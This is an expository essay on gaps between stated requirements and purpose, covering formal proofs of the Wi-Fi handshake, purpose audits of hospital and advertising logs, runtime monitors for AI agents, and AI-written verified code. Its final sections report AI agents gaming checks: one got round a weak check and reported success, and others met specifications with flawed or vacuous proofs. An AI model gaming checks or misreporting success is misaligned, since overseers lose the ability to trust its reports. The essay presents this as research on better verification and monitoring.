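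In *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way Handshake Attacks and Analysis of Security Properties*, Singh, Moreira-Sanchez and colleagues ask whether, in such attacks, the implementation violates a required property or the required properties are insufficient. For the laptop's key, they were insufficient, because a laptop could follow the standard exactly, satisfy both properties and still expose its owner's traffic.

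### A model that includes installation

The first repairs also rested on informal arguments. Vanhoef and Piessens suggested countermeasures in 2017, and the IEEE adopted a slightly different one. Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) bypassed both in *Release the Kraken*. One method used sleep mode, in which a laptop saves power by ignoring some traffic and receives the current group key again when it wakes. They concluded that preventing key reinstallation was harder than expected, and called for formal models of the standard.

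Cremers and colleagues built a formal model of the handshake using Tamarin, a program that searches for either a proof of a security property or an attack that breaks it.

| | 2005 model | 2020 model |
|---|---|---|
| Handshake | A fixed sequence of steps | States that a device can return to |
| Installing a key | Left out | An event that sets the packet number |
| Encryption | Left out | Fails if a packet number repeats |
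| Sleep mode | Left out | Included |

Tamarin users traditionally assume perfect encryption, which an attacker can break only with the key. Cremers and colleagues weakened this assumption by adding a rule that an attacker learns the key after obtaining two different messages encrypted with the same key and packet number. Real attackers usually gain less, so a proof that holds under this rule also covers them.

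With this rule in place, the main secrecy property can look almost the same as in 2005:

∀ key, secret: (the laptop installs a key derived from the secret ∧ the attacker never obtains the secret by other means) → the attacker never knows the key

But the property is now much harder to satisfy, because one repeated packet number violates it. Cremers and colleagues therefore had to prove first that no packet number repeats, which was the most complicated part of the proof.

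The IEEE standard is more than 3,000 pages long. The model covers seven kinds of state machine: two for the four-way handshake, two for distributing group keys, one for generating them and two for sleep mode. It allows any number of routers and laptops, each with any number of connections, and an attacker who controls the whole network. The analysis needed about 70 lemmas, or intermediate theorems. Tamarin proved all but three automatically, in about two hours on an eight-core computer. Two lemmas about packet numbers took nearly all of that time.

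The model reproduces the attacks on the unrepaired handshake. Cremers and colleagues added two of Vanhoef and Piessens's repairs to the model and proved that the shared secret, the laptop's key and the group key all stay secret, and that the handshake authenticates both devices. The essential repair prevents a laptop from resetting the packet number of a key it is already using. The other requires the laptop to delete the group key before going to sleep.

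These theorems also cover less than the purpose. If a laptop reinstalls a group key, an attacker may be able to replay old broadcasts to it, but this would not violate any property in the paper. Cremers and colleagues point this out, and say they neither proved such reinstallations impossible nor found one. The model also leaves out side channels and manufacturers' mistakes. Some Wi-Fi chips, for instance, kept sending data after a device had disconnected, which the standard does not allow.

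### Could someone have found the gap earlier?

The best evidence that someone could have specified key installation is a set of slides from before the proof. In *Analysis of 4-way handshake protocol in IEEE 802.11i*, Changhua He (2004) used a model checker on a simple version of the handshake, adding one field at a time to see which attacks each field prevented. The protocol diagram has "Install PTK" (the laptop's key) on both sides, but the condition that the model checker tested does not mention installation. It required, roughly, that when the router has finished, the laptop has the same fresh key.

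By that standard, the slides conclude that the handshake messages don't need a counter, because it only prevents replays of message 3, and such a replay "is harmless". This is correct if the aim is for both devices to have the same key, since the replay leaves the laptop with the key it already had. The condition could instead have been about traffic, requiring that no two packets ever have the same key and the same number. To test that, the model would have needed a packet counter and an installation step that resets that counter. A second message 3 would then have violated the condition within a few steps, and model checkers are good at finding such short violations.

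Stating the purpose in terms of the traffic is still not enough if the model treats encryption as perfect. "The attacker cannot read the packets" then follows from "the attacker does not have the key", so the proof succeeds. Even the condition about packet numbers would hold in a model where message 3 can arrive only once. The modeller has to know already that repeated packet numbers are dangerous and that messages may repeat. He and Mitchell had the condition about packet numbers in writing, but they were satisfied that it held because the counter was so long.

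The full analysis would also have been difficult in 2005. Green says that nobody examined the handshake and the encryption together because doing so is "just plain hard", with an exponential number of cases. A commenter on his post replied that the number of cases does not grow exponentially, and that the standards body could easily have had a proof if it had required one. The later work partly supports both views, since the computer needed only two hours but people had to devise 70 lemmas and realise that sleep mode mattered. The 2004 standard made the analysis harder because, as Green notes, it had no formal description of the handshake's states, only scattered pieces of pseudocode. *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, by Galois, a company that specialises in such proofs, also warns that a specification may be too imprecise to guarantee security.

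A much smaller check would probably have been enough to find the original flaw. The encryption proofs stated the condition that packet numbers must not repeat. An engineer who negated that condition, as van Lamsweerde recommends, would have looked for ways a number could repeat. The counter could run out, which He and Mitchell dealt with, or something could set it back, which leads to the installation step. This reasoning takes a page and needs no theorem prover, though it is easier to see in hindsight, as with the wet runway at Warsaw.

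To show that the repaired protocol has no other such flaw, a proof has to cover every possible run, because a single bad run is enough to break the protocol. The failed repairs of 2017 are a good reason to use the large model. Researchers have since taken a similar approach to WPA3, the successor to WPA2. *What a Mesh* (2026) models both the messages of WPA3's authentication protocol and the state machine inside each device, and notes that formal verification still focuses mainly on the messages.

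## Hospital records: a formal definition of acting for a purpose

The Wi-Fi proofs were about who could read a message. Privacy law also restricts what authorised readers may do with information. It allows a physician to open a patient's file to plan an operation but not to gossip, even though the physician may click through the same screens in both cases. To check such a rule, an auditor has to decide what an action was for.

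In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lets hospitals use a patient's records without authorisation only for a fixed list of purposes, such as treatment and billing. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers all kinds of personal data, requires organisations to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it further in ways that conflict with them (text reproduced in *EU-Agent-Bench*, 2025).

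Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012), in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, distinguish two kinds of rule. An "only for" rule permits the listed purposes and forbids all others, as HIPAA's list does. A "not for" rule forbids a particular purpose, as when Yahoo's policy said that it did not use the content of people's emails for marketing. HIPAA also has a "not for" rule, which forbids using genetic information for insurance underwriting (Bricker Graydon, *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*).

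### Labels, and who assigns them

Researchers had been designing ways to enforce such rules since at least 2002. In Byun and colleagues' approach, an administrator attaches purposes to records and job roles, and the system grants access when the two match. *PuRBAC*, from 2008, similarly assigns permissions to roles by purpose. Hayati and Abadi labelled the inputs and sections of a program so the compiler would reject any program in which billing data could reach marketing code. Others labelled whole sequences of actions. Agrawal and colleagues compared each request for data with earlier requests that claimed the same purpose, and flagged the unusual ones.

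Nearly all these methods need someone to decide which roles, pieces of code or sequences are for treatment, and none explains how to decide. The functional labels for car headlamps had the same limitation, since the program printed whatever purpose a person had typed in. Labelling by role is also too coarse, because a physician whose role is labelled "treatment" can open any record with that label, including a neighbour's.

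### An action as part of a plan

Tschantz and colleagues define an action as being for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan to satisfy that purpose as well as possible. They develop the definition using the example of a hospital physician who also owns a private practice. The practice has a new technique for finding bone damage in X-rays. The physician takes a patient's X-ray and sends it to the practice with her medical record. He says he sent them for a diagnosis, which counts as treatment, but his practice also charges for the test.

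Sending the record can be for treatment even if the diagnosis does not require it. Suppose the physician could reach a diagnosis either by sending the record or by ordering an MRI scan. He must do one of them, but neither is necessary, because he could do the other. If an action had to be necessary, neither would be for diagnosis. Tschantz and colleagues therefore require only that the action not be redundant. An action is redundant if the same sequence of actions without it would satisfy the purpose just as well. If he sends the record and skips the MRI, sending it is not redundant, because without it he would have no diagnosis. If the X-ray had already shown him the problem, sending the record would be redundant.

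They express this in a Markov decision process, in which the reward measures how well each action serves one purpose. Each later step multiplies rewards by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, so a diagnosis today is worth more than the same diagnosis tomorrow. The value of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards is:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ t(s, a)(s′) · V*(s′)

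Here r is the reward, t(s, a)(s′) is the probability that the next state is s′, and V*(s′) is the value of the best action there. A plan is optimal if it always picks an action with the highest Q*.

The numbers in the example are invented. Tschantz and colleagues suppose that the X-ray is clear enough for an immediate diagnosis 90% of the time, that the practice's test works on 80% of the others, and that any diagnosis scores 12. They don't give a value for γ, so we use 0.9.

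| Situation | Action | Value for treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No X-ray yet | Take one | 10.50 |
| X-ray is clear | Diagnose | 12 |
| X-ray is clear | Send it to the practice | 10.80 |
| X-ray is unclear | Send it to the practice | 8.64 |
| The practice's test has worked | Diagnose | 12 |
| Diagnosis made | Send it to the practice | 0 |
| Diagnosis made | Stop | 0 |

When the X-ray is clear, sending it only delays the diagnosis, so with discounting it is worse than diagnosing at once. When the X-ray is unclear, sending it is the best option and therefore counts as being for treatment, even in the 20% of cases where the test fails. The last two rows are a tie, so under ordinary optimality the physician could keep sending the record after the diagnosis. To prevent this, Tschantz and colleagues add a "stop" action and reject any optimal plan that continues when another optimal plan would have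 stopped. They prove that at least one plan always remains.

### Checking a log

The auditor sees a log of states and actions but not the physician's plan. The AUDIT algorithm takes the model and the log as input and works as follows.

1. Check that the log is possible. Every state and action must be in the model, each state must be able to follow from the one before, and the person must always do the same thing in the same state. If not, return "true".
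2. Solve the model to find V* for every state.
3. For each logged action, calculate Q*. If it is lower than V* for that state, some other action would have served the purpose better, so return "true".
4. If Q* is zero or less and the action is not "stop", the action is redundant, so return "true".
5. If every action passes, return "false".

A result of "true" means that nobody planning perfectly for this purpose could have produced the log. Suppose the physician took an X-ray, found it clear, sent it to his practice and then made the diagnosis. Step 3 compares 10.80 with 12 and returns "true", so he broke the rule that he may send records only for treatment. If the X-ray had been unclear, every action would pass and the result would be "false".

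A result of "False" does not show that the physician obeyed the rule, because he might have done the same things for another purpose. Tschantz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to prove compliance with an "only for" rule. They regard this as a minor loss because the physician is at least doing the right things, even if his reasons might be wrong.

For a "not for" rule, the auditor runs the algorithm with the forbidden purpose as the reward, and the meaning of "true" is reversed.

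| Rule | Reward in the model | "True" | "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only for treatment | Quality of treatment | Rule broken | Undecided |
| Not for profit | Profit | Rule obeyed | Undecided |

Many undecided logs will be innocent, so Tschantz and colleagues suggest investigating only those that fit profit and do not fit treatment.

Their example of an undecided case contains a mistake. The physician earns a profit of 9 whenever he sends a record and 0 for anything else, and they say that the honest plan is also optimal for profit. By their own test it isn't, because a physician who wanted only profit would also send the clear X-rays, and would stop after sending one. In the log with the unclear X-ray, he goes on to diagnose, which earns him nothing. Step 4 therefore returns "true", and the audit certifies that he did not act for profit.

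The general point still holds if the example is changed slightly so that the practice is paid only when it delivers a diagnosis. The whole log then fits both purposes. But the uncorrected example shows a weakness in "not for" audits, which would clear a physician who refers a patient for the money and then conscientiously finishes the job.

### Reading records in advance

The algorithm can also help a hospital write rules before anyone acts. Some regions of the US pool their medical records, and a physician might wonder whether reading the file of someone who may never become a patient counts as treatment. Tschantz and colleagues modelled a physician who can either read a file, which helps with one patient, or study the medical literature, which helps a little with every patient.

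If each person in the pool has a 1 in 100 chance of being the next patient, reading a person's file is for treatment only when it improves that person's care at least about 97 times as much as studying would. At a 1 in 10,000 chance, the figure is about 9,700. A compliance officer could turn this into a rule that physicians may read a stranger's file only if they have reason to expect a visit from that person.

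In two runs of the model, the best plan was to read files while a patient was waiting. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies (Full Version)* explains that those runs gave treating a patient without preparation a very low score compared with the benefit of preparation. No hospital would accept that plan as good treatment, so the scores were wrong. The models were also tiny. On a small laptop, one audit took up to 27 seconds with 64 states and up to 70 minutes with 625 states, although nobody had optimized the program for speed.

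### What people mean by "purpose"

Such a definition is useful only if it matches what writers and readers of privacy policies mean by "purpose". Tschantz and colleagues tested theirs against a rival definition they found implicit in earlier work, under which an action is for a purpose if it actually furthers that purpose.

They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and received 207 completed questionnaires. They excluded 20 people who got plain facts about the scenarios wrong, leaving 187. Each participant read a hospital policy that staff would share records with an outside specialist only to treat the patient, followed by four stories about a case worker who shared a record. The stories differed in the sole goal of the case worker's plan and in whether the specialist succeeded in treating the patient. The last two columns show how participants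 answered when asked if the case worker had obeyed the policy. The remaining participants said they didn't know.

| Goal of the plan | Treatment | Planning account | Rival account | Obeyed | Not obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient | Succeeded | Obeyed | Obeyed | 97% | 2% |
| Treat the patient | Failed | Obeyed | Not obeyed | 95% | 4% |
| Cut costs | Succeeded | Not obeyed | Obeyed | 24% | 71% |
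| Cut costs | Failed | Not obeyed | Not obeyed | 17% | 79% |

The two accounts disagree about the middle rows, and in both rows large majorities gave the answer that the planning account predicts. When the goal was to cut costs, whether the action succeeded made a small but statistically significant difference to people's answers, so the rival account may describe how a minority of people think.

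Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that their questionnaire somewhat favoured the planning account, because every story mentioned a plan. The cost-cutting stories were also odd. In a pilot, one participant objected that sending records to a specialist would not save a hospital money, and concluded that the purpose must have been treatment.

The results are good evidence that purpose depends on the plan more than the outcome. They don't support the algorithm's stricter condition, that the plan be the best available, because no story described a case worker who sincerely wanted to treat the patient but planned badly. Participants also read the goal in the story, whereas hospital logs don't record it.

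### Using information without leaving a trace

Some rules restrict the use of a fact rather than a visible action. In *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (2013), Tschantz, Datta and Wing give the example of an advertising network that has promised not to use visitors' gender for marketing. The network may look up a visitor's record, which includes gender, for other reasons. The log shows that the network saw the visitor's gender, but not whether the network used it.

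To represent what the network knows, they use a partially observable Markov decision process. In this model, the planner cannot see the state directly. It assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities after each observation, and chooses its actions accordingly. The network has three adverts, with these invented scores:

| Advert | Score with a woman | Score with a man | Average |
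|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

Suppose that half the visitors are women and that the database always records gender. With the paper's discount factor of 0.9, looking up the visitor and then showing the matching advert is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is more than the value of showing advert 2 immediately.

The auditor models a network that keeps its promise by merging the observations "female" and "male" into one, which Tschantz and colleagues call simulating ignorance. A lookup then reveals nothing useful, and the best plan is to show everyone advert 2. If the log contains advert 1, the audit returns "true" because 6 is less than 7. The auditor also has to interpret the promise, for example by deciding whether the network may use the fact that a record lists no gender.

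Tschantz and colleagues give two definitions of compliance. The cognitive definition requires the network to choose its plan using the merged model. The behaviourist definition requires only that the network's actions match a plan that such a network could have chosen. An auditor can check only the behaviourist definition, which has a loophole. If the network has to look up every visitor before showing an advert, and advert 2 comes in two equally good versions, the network can show one version to women and the other to men. Each visitor's log passes, although the network is plainly using gender.

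They reply that this use brings no marketing benefit, so it must serve some other purpose. That is consistent with their definition, but it would not satisfy a visitor who wanted the network to ignore her gender altogether. An auditor could detect this use by comparing a man's logs with a woman's, much as the seL4 team compared two runs to define confidentiality.

### Where the definition is weakest

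The auditor has to supply both the model and the reward function, which correspond to the domain assumptions and the requirement in a satisfaction argument. The verdict is only as reliable as these two inputs. For example, the hospital model assumes that a second opinion never improves a diagnosis. If a second opinion on a clear X-ray raised the score from 12 to 14, sending the X-ray would be worth 0.9 × 14 = 12.6, more than the 12 for diagnosing without one. The physician who sent it would then be innocent, and the auditor would accuse any colleague who diagnosed the patient without asking. If the score rose only to 13, sending would be worth 11.7, below 12, and the verdicts would switch back. Unlike the costs in aircraft collision avoidance, which engineers tuned against thousands of encounters, these numbers may decide whether someone has broken the law, and the person under investigation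 may reasonably dispute them.

People also don't plan perfectly. In an earlier report, *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), Tschantz, Datta and Wing acknowledge that the definition holds people to too high a standard. Under an "only for" rule, an honest physician who misses the best plan looks guilty. They see a benefit in this false alarm, because it shows where his planning could improve. The error is more serious under a "not for" rule, because someone who pursues profit clumsily looks innocent. They suggest scrutinising anyone whose actions fit no allowed purpose and bring some profit, even if not the maximum. No complete theory of how people plan with limited time and knowledge was available to replace the assumption of perfect planning.

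One action can also serve two purposes. The 2011 report describes a hypothetical man from Philadelphia who has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture in Washington. He would drive to either city if it were his only trip, because driving is cheaper, but he can reach both in time only by flying. The conference has agreed to pay his travel expenses for the lecture, which raises the question of whether his flight to Washington was for the lecture.

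Without the meeting he would have driven, so a strict auditor could say that the flight was not only for the lecture. His employer has even less reason to pay for it. Suppose an action is for every purpose without which he would not have chosen it. Then both flights are for both events, and the conference should apparently help to pay for the New York flight. Tschantz and colleagues find that counterintuitive and leave the case unsolved. Adding the two rewards together, as is usually done, makes the problem worse, because nobody can tell from the total which purpose led to which action.

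The same report suggests a practical way to avoid these difficulties. Many hospitals would forbid physicians to refer patients to their own practices, or would require a second opinion first. An auditor can check compliance with either rule from the log without asking about anyone's motives. But some patients who would have benefited from the practice's test don't get it. On this view, the people who write the rules consider purpose, but the rules mention only observable actions.

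### Later work, and AI agents as the auditee

Automated checking has mostly taken that approach. Datta's *Privacy through Accountability* describes an algorithm that checks policy clauses on matters such as timing and returns the clauses about purposes for someone to check by other means. Jafari's *Modelling and Enforcing Purpose in Privacy Policies* (2013) defines purposes through an organisation's workflows and enforces them as the work happens. Tschantz and colleagues consider their approach and Jafari's complementary, since their definition could justify the workflows that Jafari's method takes as given.

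The question arises again with AI agents, programs built on language models that read files, send messages and call other software for a user. An agent chooses its own steps, so it is hard to say in advance what data it will process or why, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) adds that completing a task does not show that the agent stayed within the authority its user gave it. Most of the survey participants judged the case worker who cut costs and happened to help the patient similarly.

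Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, built a monitor that checks each of an agent's actions against four GDPR principles, including purpose limitation. For example, a shopping assistant may act for support, sales or marketing. If a user asks it to export data for analytics, the monitor blocks the call because the policy does not list that purpose. No attack succeeded when the monitor recognised types of personal data perfectly. When they introduced a 10% error rate in that recognition, at most 12% of attacks succeeded and at most 16% of legitimate actions set off a false alarm.

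These results are useful for rules about declared purposes, but the policy labels each tool in advance. Looking up a customer counts as "support" unless the request names another purpose, so the monitor still depends on whoever assigns the labels. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes deriving the label from the user's current request and issuing a short-lived certificate that narrows what the agent may do. It does not treat the certificate as proof that later uses of the data serve the same purpose. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) formally defines what it means for an agent to stay aligned with its task, but the definition relies on a function that determines whether a series of actions serves the user's objective. Building an accurate one remains an open problem.

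In *Local Allow, Global Deny* (October 2026), Pandey, Jain and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation that appears only when runs are compared. Suppose an assistant is allowed to share when its user is free but not why she is busy. It offers Tuesday if a blocked hour is an ordinary meeting, but Thursday if that hour is a confidential job interview. Each offer is acceptable on its own, but the choice between them depends on the secret. Nine language models almost always approved the actions when asked about them one by one, but detected the problem when they saw both runs together.

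The advertising audit could find a violation in a single log because it assumed a model in which advert 2 was the best choice for anyone who did not know the visitor's gender, so choosing advert 1 was suspicious by itself. Pandey and colleagues make no assumption about what the assistant should be maximising, so they avoid the disputed reward function but need a second run for comparison.

An auditor can seldom get that second run from a physician, who will not see the same patient again with one fact changed. Getting it from software is much easier, because the auditor can give the assistant two calendars that differ only in the reason for the blocked hour. But a language model may answer differently even when given the same input, so the auditor needs many runs with each calendar, and comparing them gives statistical evidence rather than proof.

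## AI-written code: turning a request into a checkable specification

Someone who asks an AI model for a program states its purpose first, usually in a sentence or two of English, whereas a hospital auditor has to infer a purpose from a log of actions. The model may then write the code faster than anyone can read it. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the difference between what the user means and what the program does the intent gap. He wants AI to translate each request into formal specifications that a computer can check against the code, which he calls intent formalisation.

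### Two readings of one request

Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user wants a single copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4]. Another wants every repeated number gone, which gives [1, 3, 4]. In Python, the two programs could be:

```
# Reading A: keep one copy of each number
list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))

# Reading B: drop every number that occurs more than once
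[x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]
```

According to Lahiri, a language model typically writes the program for reading A, and nothing in its code would alert a user who meant B. A postcondition makes the difference explicit. Writing n(x) for the number of times x occurs in the input:

- *Postcondition A:* ∀x (x ∈ result ↔ n(x) ≥ 1), and no number occurs twice in the result.
- *Postcondition B:* ∀x (x ∈ result ↔ n(x) = 1).

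The table shows which outputs each one accepts for the input [1, 2, 3, 2, 4].

| Output | Postcondition A | Postcondition B |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | Accepts | Rejects, because 2 occurs twice in the input |
| [1, 3, 4] | Rejects, because 2 is missing | Accepts |
| [4, 3, 1] | Rejects, because 2 is missing | Accepts |
| [1, 1, 3, 4] | Rejects | Accepts |

The program for A passes postcondition A and fails postcondition B, and the program for B does the reverse. Both programs pass both postconditions on a list without repeats, such as [5, 6, 7], so a test on that list would not distinguish them.

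The last row shows a mistake in postcondition B, which is logically equivalent to the one Lahiri gives. B accepts an output that contains 1 twice, although the code was meant to remove duplicates. It needs the same extra clause as A. Neither postcondition constrains the order of the output, and only the context could show whether the user would mind [4, 3, 1].

### From single tests to whole languages

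Lahiri arranges specifications in a range, from those that cover a few cases to those that determine the whole program.

| Kind | Example | How a computer uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] must give [1, 3, 4] | Runs the program on that input |
| Runtime contract | An assertion of postcondition B inside the program | Evaluates it each time the program runs |
| Logical contract | Postcondition B for every possible list, in a language such as Dafny | Tries to prove it before the program runs |
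| Domain-specific language | A complete description of a data format | Generates the code from it |

Tests take little effort and work in any programming language, but they check only the inputs they include. A runtime contract covers every input the program receives, but it catches a wrong answer only after the program has produced it. Logical contracts cover all possible inputs but require much more effort.

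In a system called 3DGen (2025), AI agents translate the English standards for network protocols into a domain-specific language, a specialised notation that a verified compiler turns into parsers, the programs that read incoming data. 3DGen has produced parsers for 20 standard formats. The compiler's proof removes most doubts about the code, but the agents may still have misread the English.

Lahiri would have developers start with tests for the points most likely to be misread and add stronger specifications where the software needs to be more reliable, rather than formalise everything.

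### Testing a specification before the code exists

A test consists of an input *i* and a correct output *o*. Anyone can substitute both into a postcondition S and see whether it is true, without having a program. Lahiri uses this to define two measures relative to a set of tests T:

- S is *sound* on T if S(i, o) is true for every test (i, o) in T.
- To measure *completeness*, replace each correct output *o* with wrong outputs o′. The score is the fraction of these for which S(i, o′) is false.

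In general, a sound specification accepts all correct behaviour and a complete one rejects all incorrect behaviour. Lahiri's versions of these properties are checked on a finite sample.

He applies them to a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function returning the common elements of two lists, *a* and *b*. It required that:

- ∀x (x ∈ result → x ∈ a ∧ x ∈ b)
- no number occurs twice in the result.

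Expert reviewers had rated this specification "strong". If *a* is [1, 2, 3] and *b* is [2, 3, 4], the correct output is [2, 3].

| Output | Original specification | With ↔ in place of → |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3] (correct) | Accepts | Accepts |
| [2, 5] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2, 2] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [ ] | Accepts | Rejects |

The original specification is sound on this test, but it rejects only two of the four wrong outputs, so its completeness is 50%. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it, and a verifier would easily prove that program correct. Changing one arrow in the specification fixes it. In the full evaluation, the automated measures also revealed three specifications that experts had mislabelled and two with copying errors.

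The completeness score depends heavily on the choice of wrong outputs. If the only wrong outputs had been [2, 5] and [2, 2], the original would have scored 100%. Lahiri therefore wants the wrong outputs to resemble mistakes that people and AI models make.

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *VeriContest*. They collected 1,006 competitive-programming problems and gave each a formal specification, which experts reviewed. They then produced a median of 2,610 wrong outputs per problem, partly by running deliberately flawed versions of the correct programs. These outputs exposed 60 postconditions that were too weak. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or [−1, −1] if the number is absent. Its postcondition accepted [−9, −8] because it didn't require each position to be either −1 or at least zero.

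Changing the outputs tests only the postcondition. The precondition P can also make a specification worthless, because a contract requires only that:

∀x (P(x) → Q(x, C(x)))

Here C(x) is the program's output and Q is the postcondition. If the precondition P is false for every input, every program satisfies the contract. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) constructed a specification that passes every test of its postcondition but accepts none of the inputs the user needs. They recommend a separate score for the share of required inputs that the precondition accepts.

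All these measures need someone to say which outputs are correct. If the person or model writing the tests for "remove duplicates" uses reading A, postcondition A will get perfect scores even when the user meant B.

### Asking the user about the right cases

Since 2022, Lahiri and colleagues have developed TiCoder, which is designed to get answers directly from the user with as few questions as possible.

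1. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests.
2. TiCoder picks a test on which the candidates disagree.
3. The user answers that the expected output is right, wrong or undefined.
4. TiCoder discards the candidates that conflict with the answer, and repeats the process.

Suppose a user asks for the shared elements of two lists. TiCoder might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the candidate programs that keep repeats. The user has settled a point that the request left open, without reading any code or logic.

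In a study published in 2024, 15 professional developers judged AI-generated code with and without TiCoder. With it, the share they evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84%, and they reported less mental effort. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, but the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The study measured how well developers recognise correct code, so its results matter most when developers review the code.

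TiCoder's questions depend on disagreement among the candidates. If the model generates only candidates that follow reading A, they all return [1, 2, 3, 4], and TiCoder does not ask about the 2. Lahiri also mentions that generating many candidates for large programs requires a lot of computation.

Models can also write postconditions without asking anyone. In another 2024 study, Madeline Endres and colleagues, including Lahiri, had models write them from English descriptions of Java code in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs. The postconditions caught one bug in eight, including some missed by Daikon, an older tool. Daikon infers rules from what a program does when it runs, so it can treat a bug as normal behaviour, much as the Aberystwyth tools accepted whatever the intact circuit did. An English description is a separate source of intent. The study used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama, which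 date from 2022 and 2023. GPT-4 wrote much better postconditions than the other two, so the rate for current models is probably higher.

### What models can now specify and prove

Two benchmarks from 2025 use Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs. *Verina* (2025) has 189 tasks, each with a description, a program, a specification and tests. *Clever* (2025) has 161 requests. For each request, the model must write a specification and prove it equivalent to a hidden, human-written one, then write a program and prove that it meets the hidden specification. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed all these steps for one request.

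When the specifications are given, proof is no longer much of an obstacle on tasks of this size. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that the company's prover settled 183 of Verina's 189 cases, proving 160 programs correct and 23 incorrect. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* reports a 100% score for that company's prover.

Larger and broader benchmarks followed in 2026. VeriContest requires a specification, Rust code and a proof. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriCodeBench, which requires the same in C, Java, Rust and Python. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) supplies the specifications but requires code and proofs for whole repositories, in which many functions depend on each other.

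| Benchmark | What the system must produce | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Verina | A proof or refutation for each of 189 given programs | 100% (Aleph) |
| Clever | Specification, code and proofs for 161 requests | 59 by the benchmark's own rule (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| VeriContest | Specification, code and proof for 1,006 requests, in one attempt | 6.8% (GPT-5.5) |
| VeriCodeBench | Specification and verified code for 400 requests, with repairs | 65.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) |
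| Vero | Code and proofs for 43 repositories | 27 (GPT-5.5) |

The VeriContest figure is low because the specification, code and proof must all be right for the same request, and models often fail at the specification and more often at the proof. Even when GPT-5.5 had the correct specification and code, it proved only 13.8% of the programs correct in one attempt. Repair helps, but on a sample of 200 problems, more than half of the proofs still failed after ten rounds of it. Newer models have replaced the ones in the table, so some of these results are probably out of date.

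On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of the requests but a correct specification for only 57.2%. Replacing the English request with a correct formal specification lowered its success at writing code to 77.4%. Xie and colleagues suggest that models have seen in training many English problems with solutions, but few formal specifications with matching code.

People also find specifications hard to write. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) investigated why agents kept failing on the Clever benchmark and found flaws in 80 of the 161 human-written specifications. The benchmark's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. When Sosso and colleagues counted any defensible specification as correct, instead of requiring a match with the hidden one, the best agent succeeded on 151 requests.

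Clever's equivalence test has a loophole as well. Writing P and Q for two specifications and *f* for a program, it asks for a proof of:

∀f ((∀x P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x Q(f, x)))

If no program can satisfy either specification, both sides are false for every *f*, so the statement is true. Two impossible specifications therefore count as equivalent even if they have nothing else in common. Claude's agent proved two such equivalences on flawed entries.

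### When one model writes both the specification and the code

A model asked to "remove duplicates" can interpret the request differently from what the user meant, write a postcondition and a program for that interpretation, and prove that the program satisfies the postcondition. The proof is valid, but it doesn't alert the user to the misunderstanding.

Qian and colleagues measured how often code passes verification against an incomplete specification. In VeriCodeBench, a model writes its own specification and then code to meet it. A separate program checks whether the specification covers a hidden list of obligations that people drew up from the request. Across four models and four languages, 71% of the programs passed the verifier, but only 44% passed and also had a specification covering every obligation. Nearly two in five verified programs therefore had a specification that omitted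 at least one obligation.

How often a verified program covers the whole request varies greatly by language. Claude Sonnet 5 produced 79 verified programs out of 100 in Python, and 76 of them covered the whole request. In C it produced 73, but only 30 of them covered the whole request. C programs handle memory directly, so their specifications also have to state details such as which parts of memory a function may change, and users rarely think to mention these details.

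Repairing the code can't add a requirement that's missing from the specification, because the repairs leave the specification unchanged. With verifier feedback, DeepSeek V3.2 raised its verified C programs from 34 to 60, but the number that covered the whole request rose only from 8 to 11. Better specifications are also harder to meet. When Kimi-K2.7-Code listed the requirements before formalising them, its coverage in Rust rose from 70% to 76%, but the number of programs that passed the verifier fell from 91 to 60. Developers who judged a model only by whether its code passed the verifier would therefore tend to select weak specifications. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) treats provability and agreement with the request as a single goal.

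*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes similar failures in security software that AI agents wrote and proved. In one program, a transposed key derivation passed every proof obligation. An encoder was correct for only one set of parameters, and one agent got round a weak check and reported success. The paper concludes that an agent can achieve only what it receives feedback on. It also estimates that agents made this level of assurance 20 to 40 times cheaper, which is a good reason to improve the feedback rather than abandon the method.

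One remedy is to have someone other than the code's author write the specification, as in Vero. This prevents the code and the specification from sharing a misreading of the request, but the specification may still omit part of the purpose. In five cases, Vero's agents replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one. The new code met every specification because none of them covered speed.

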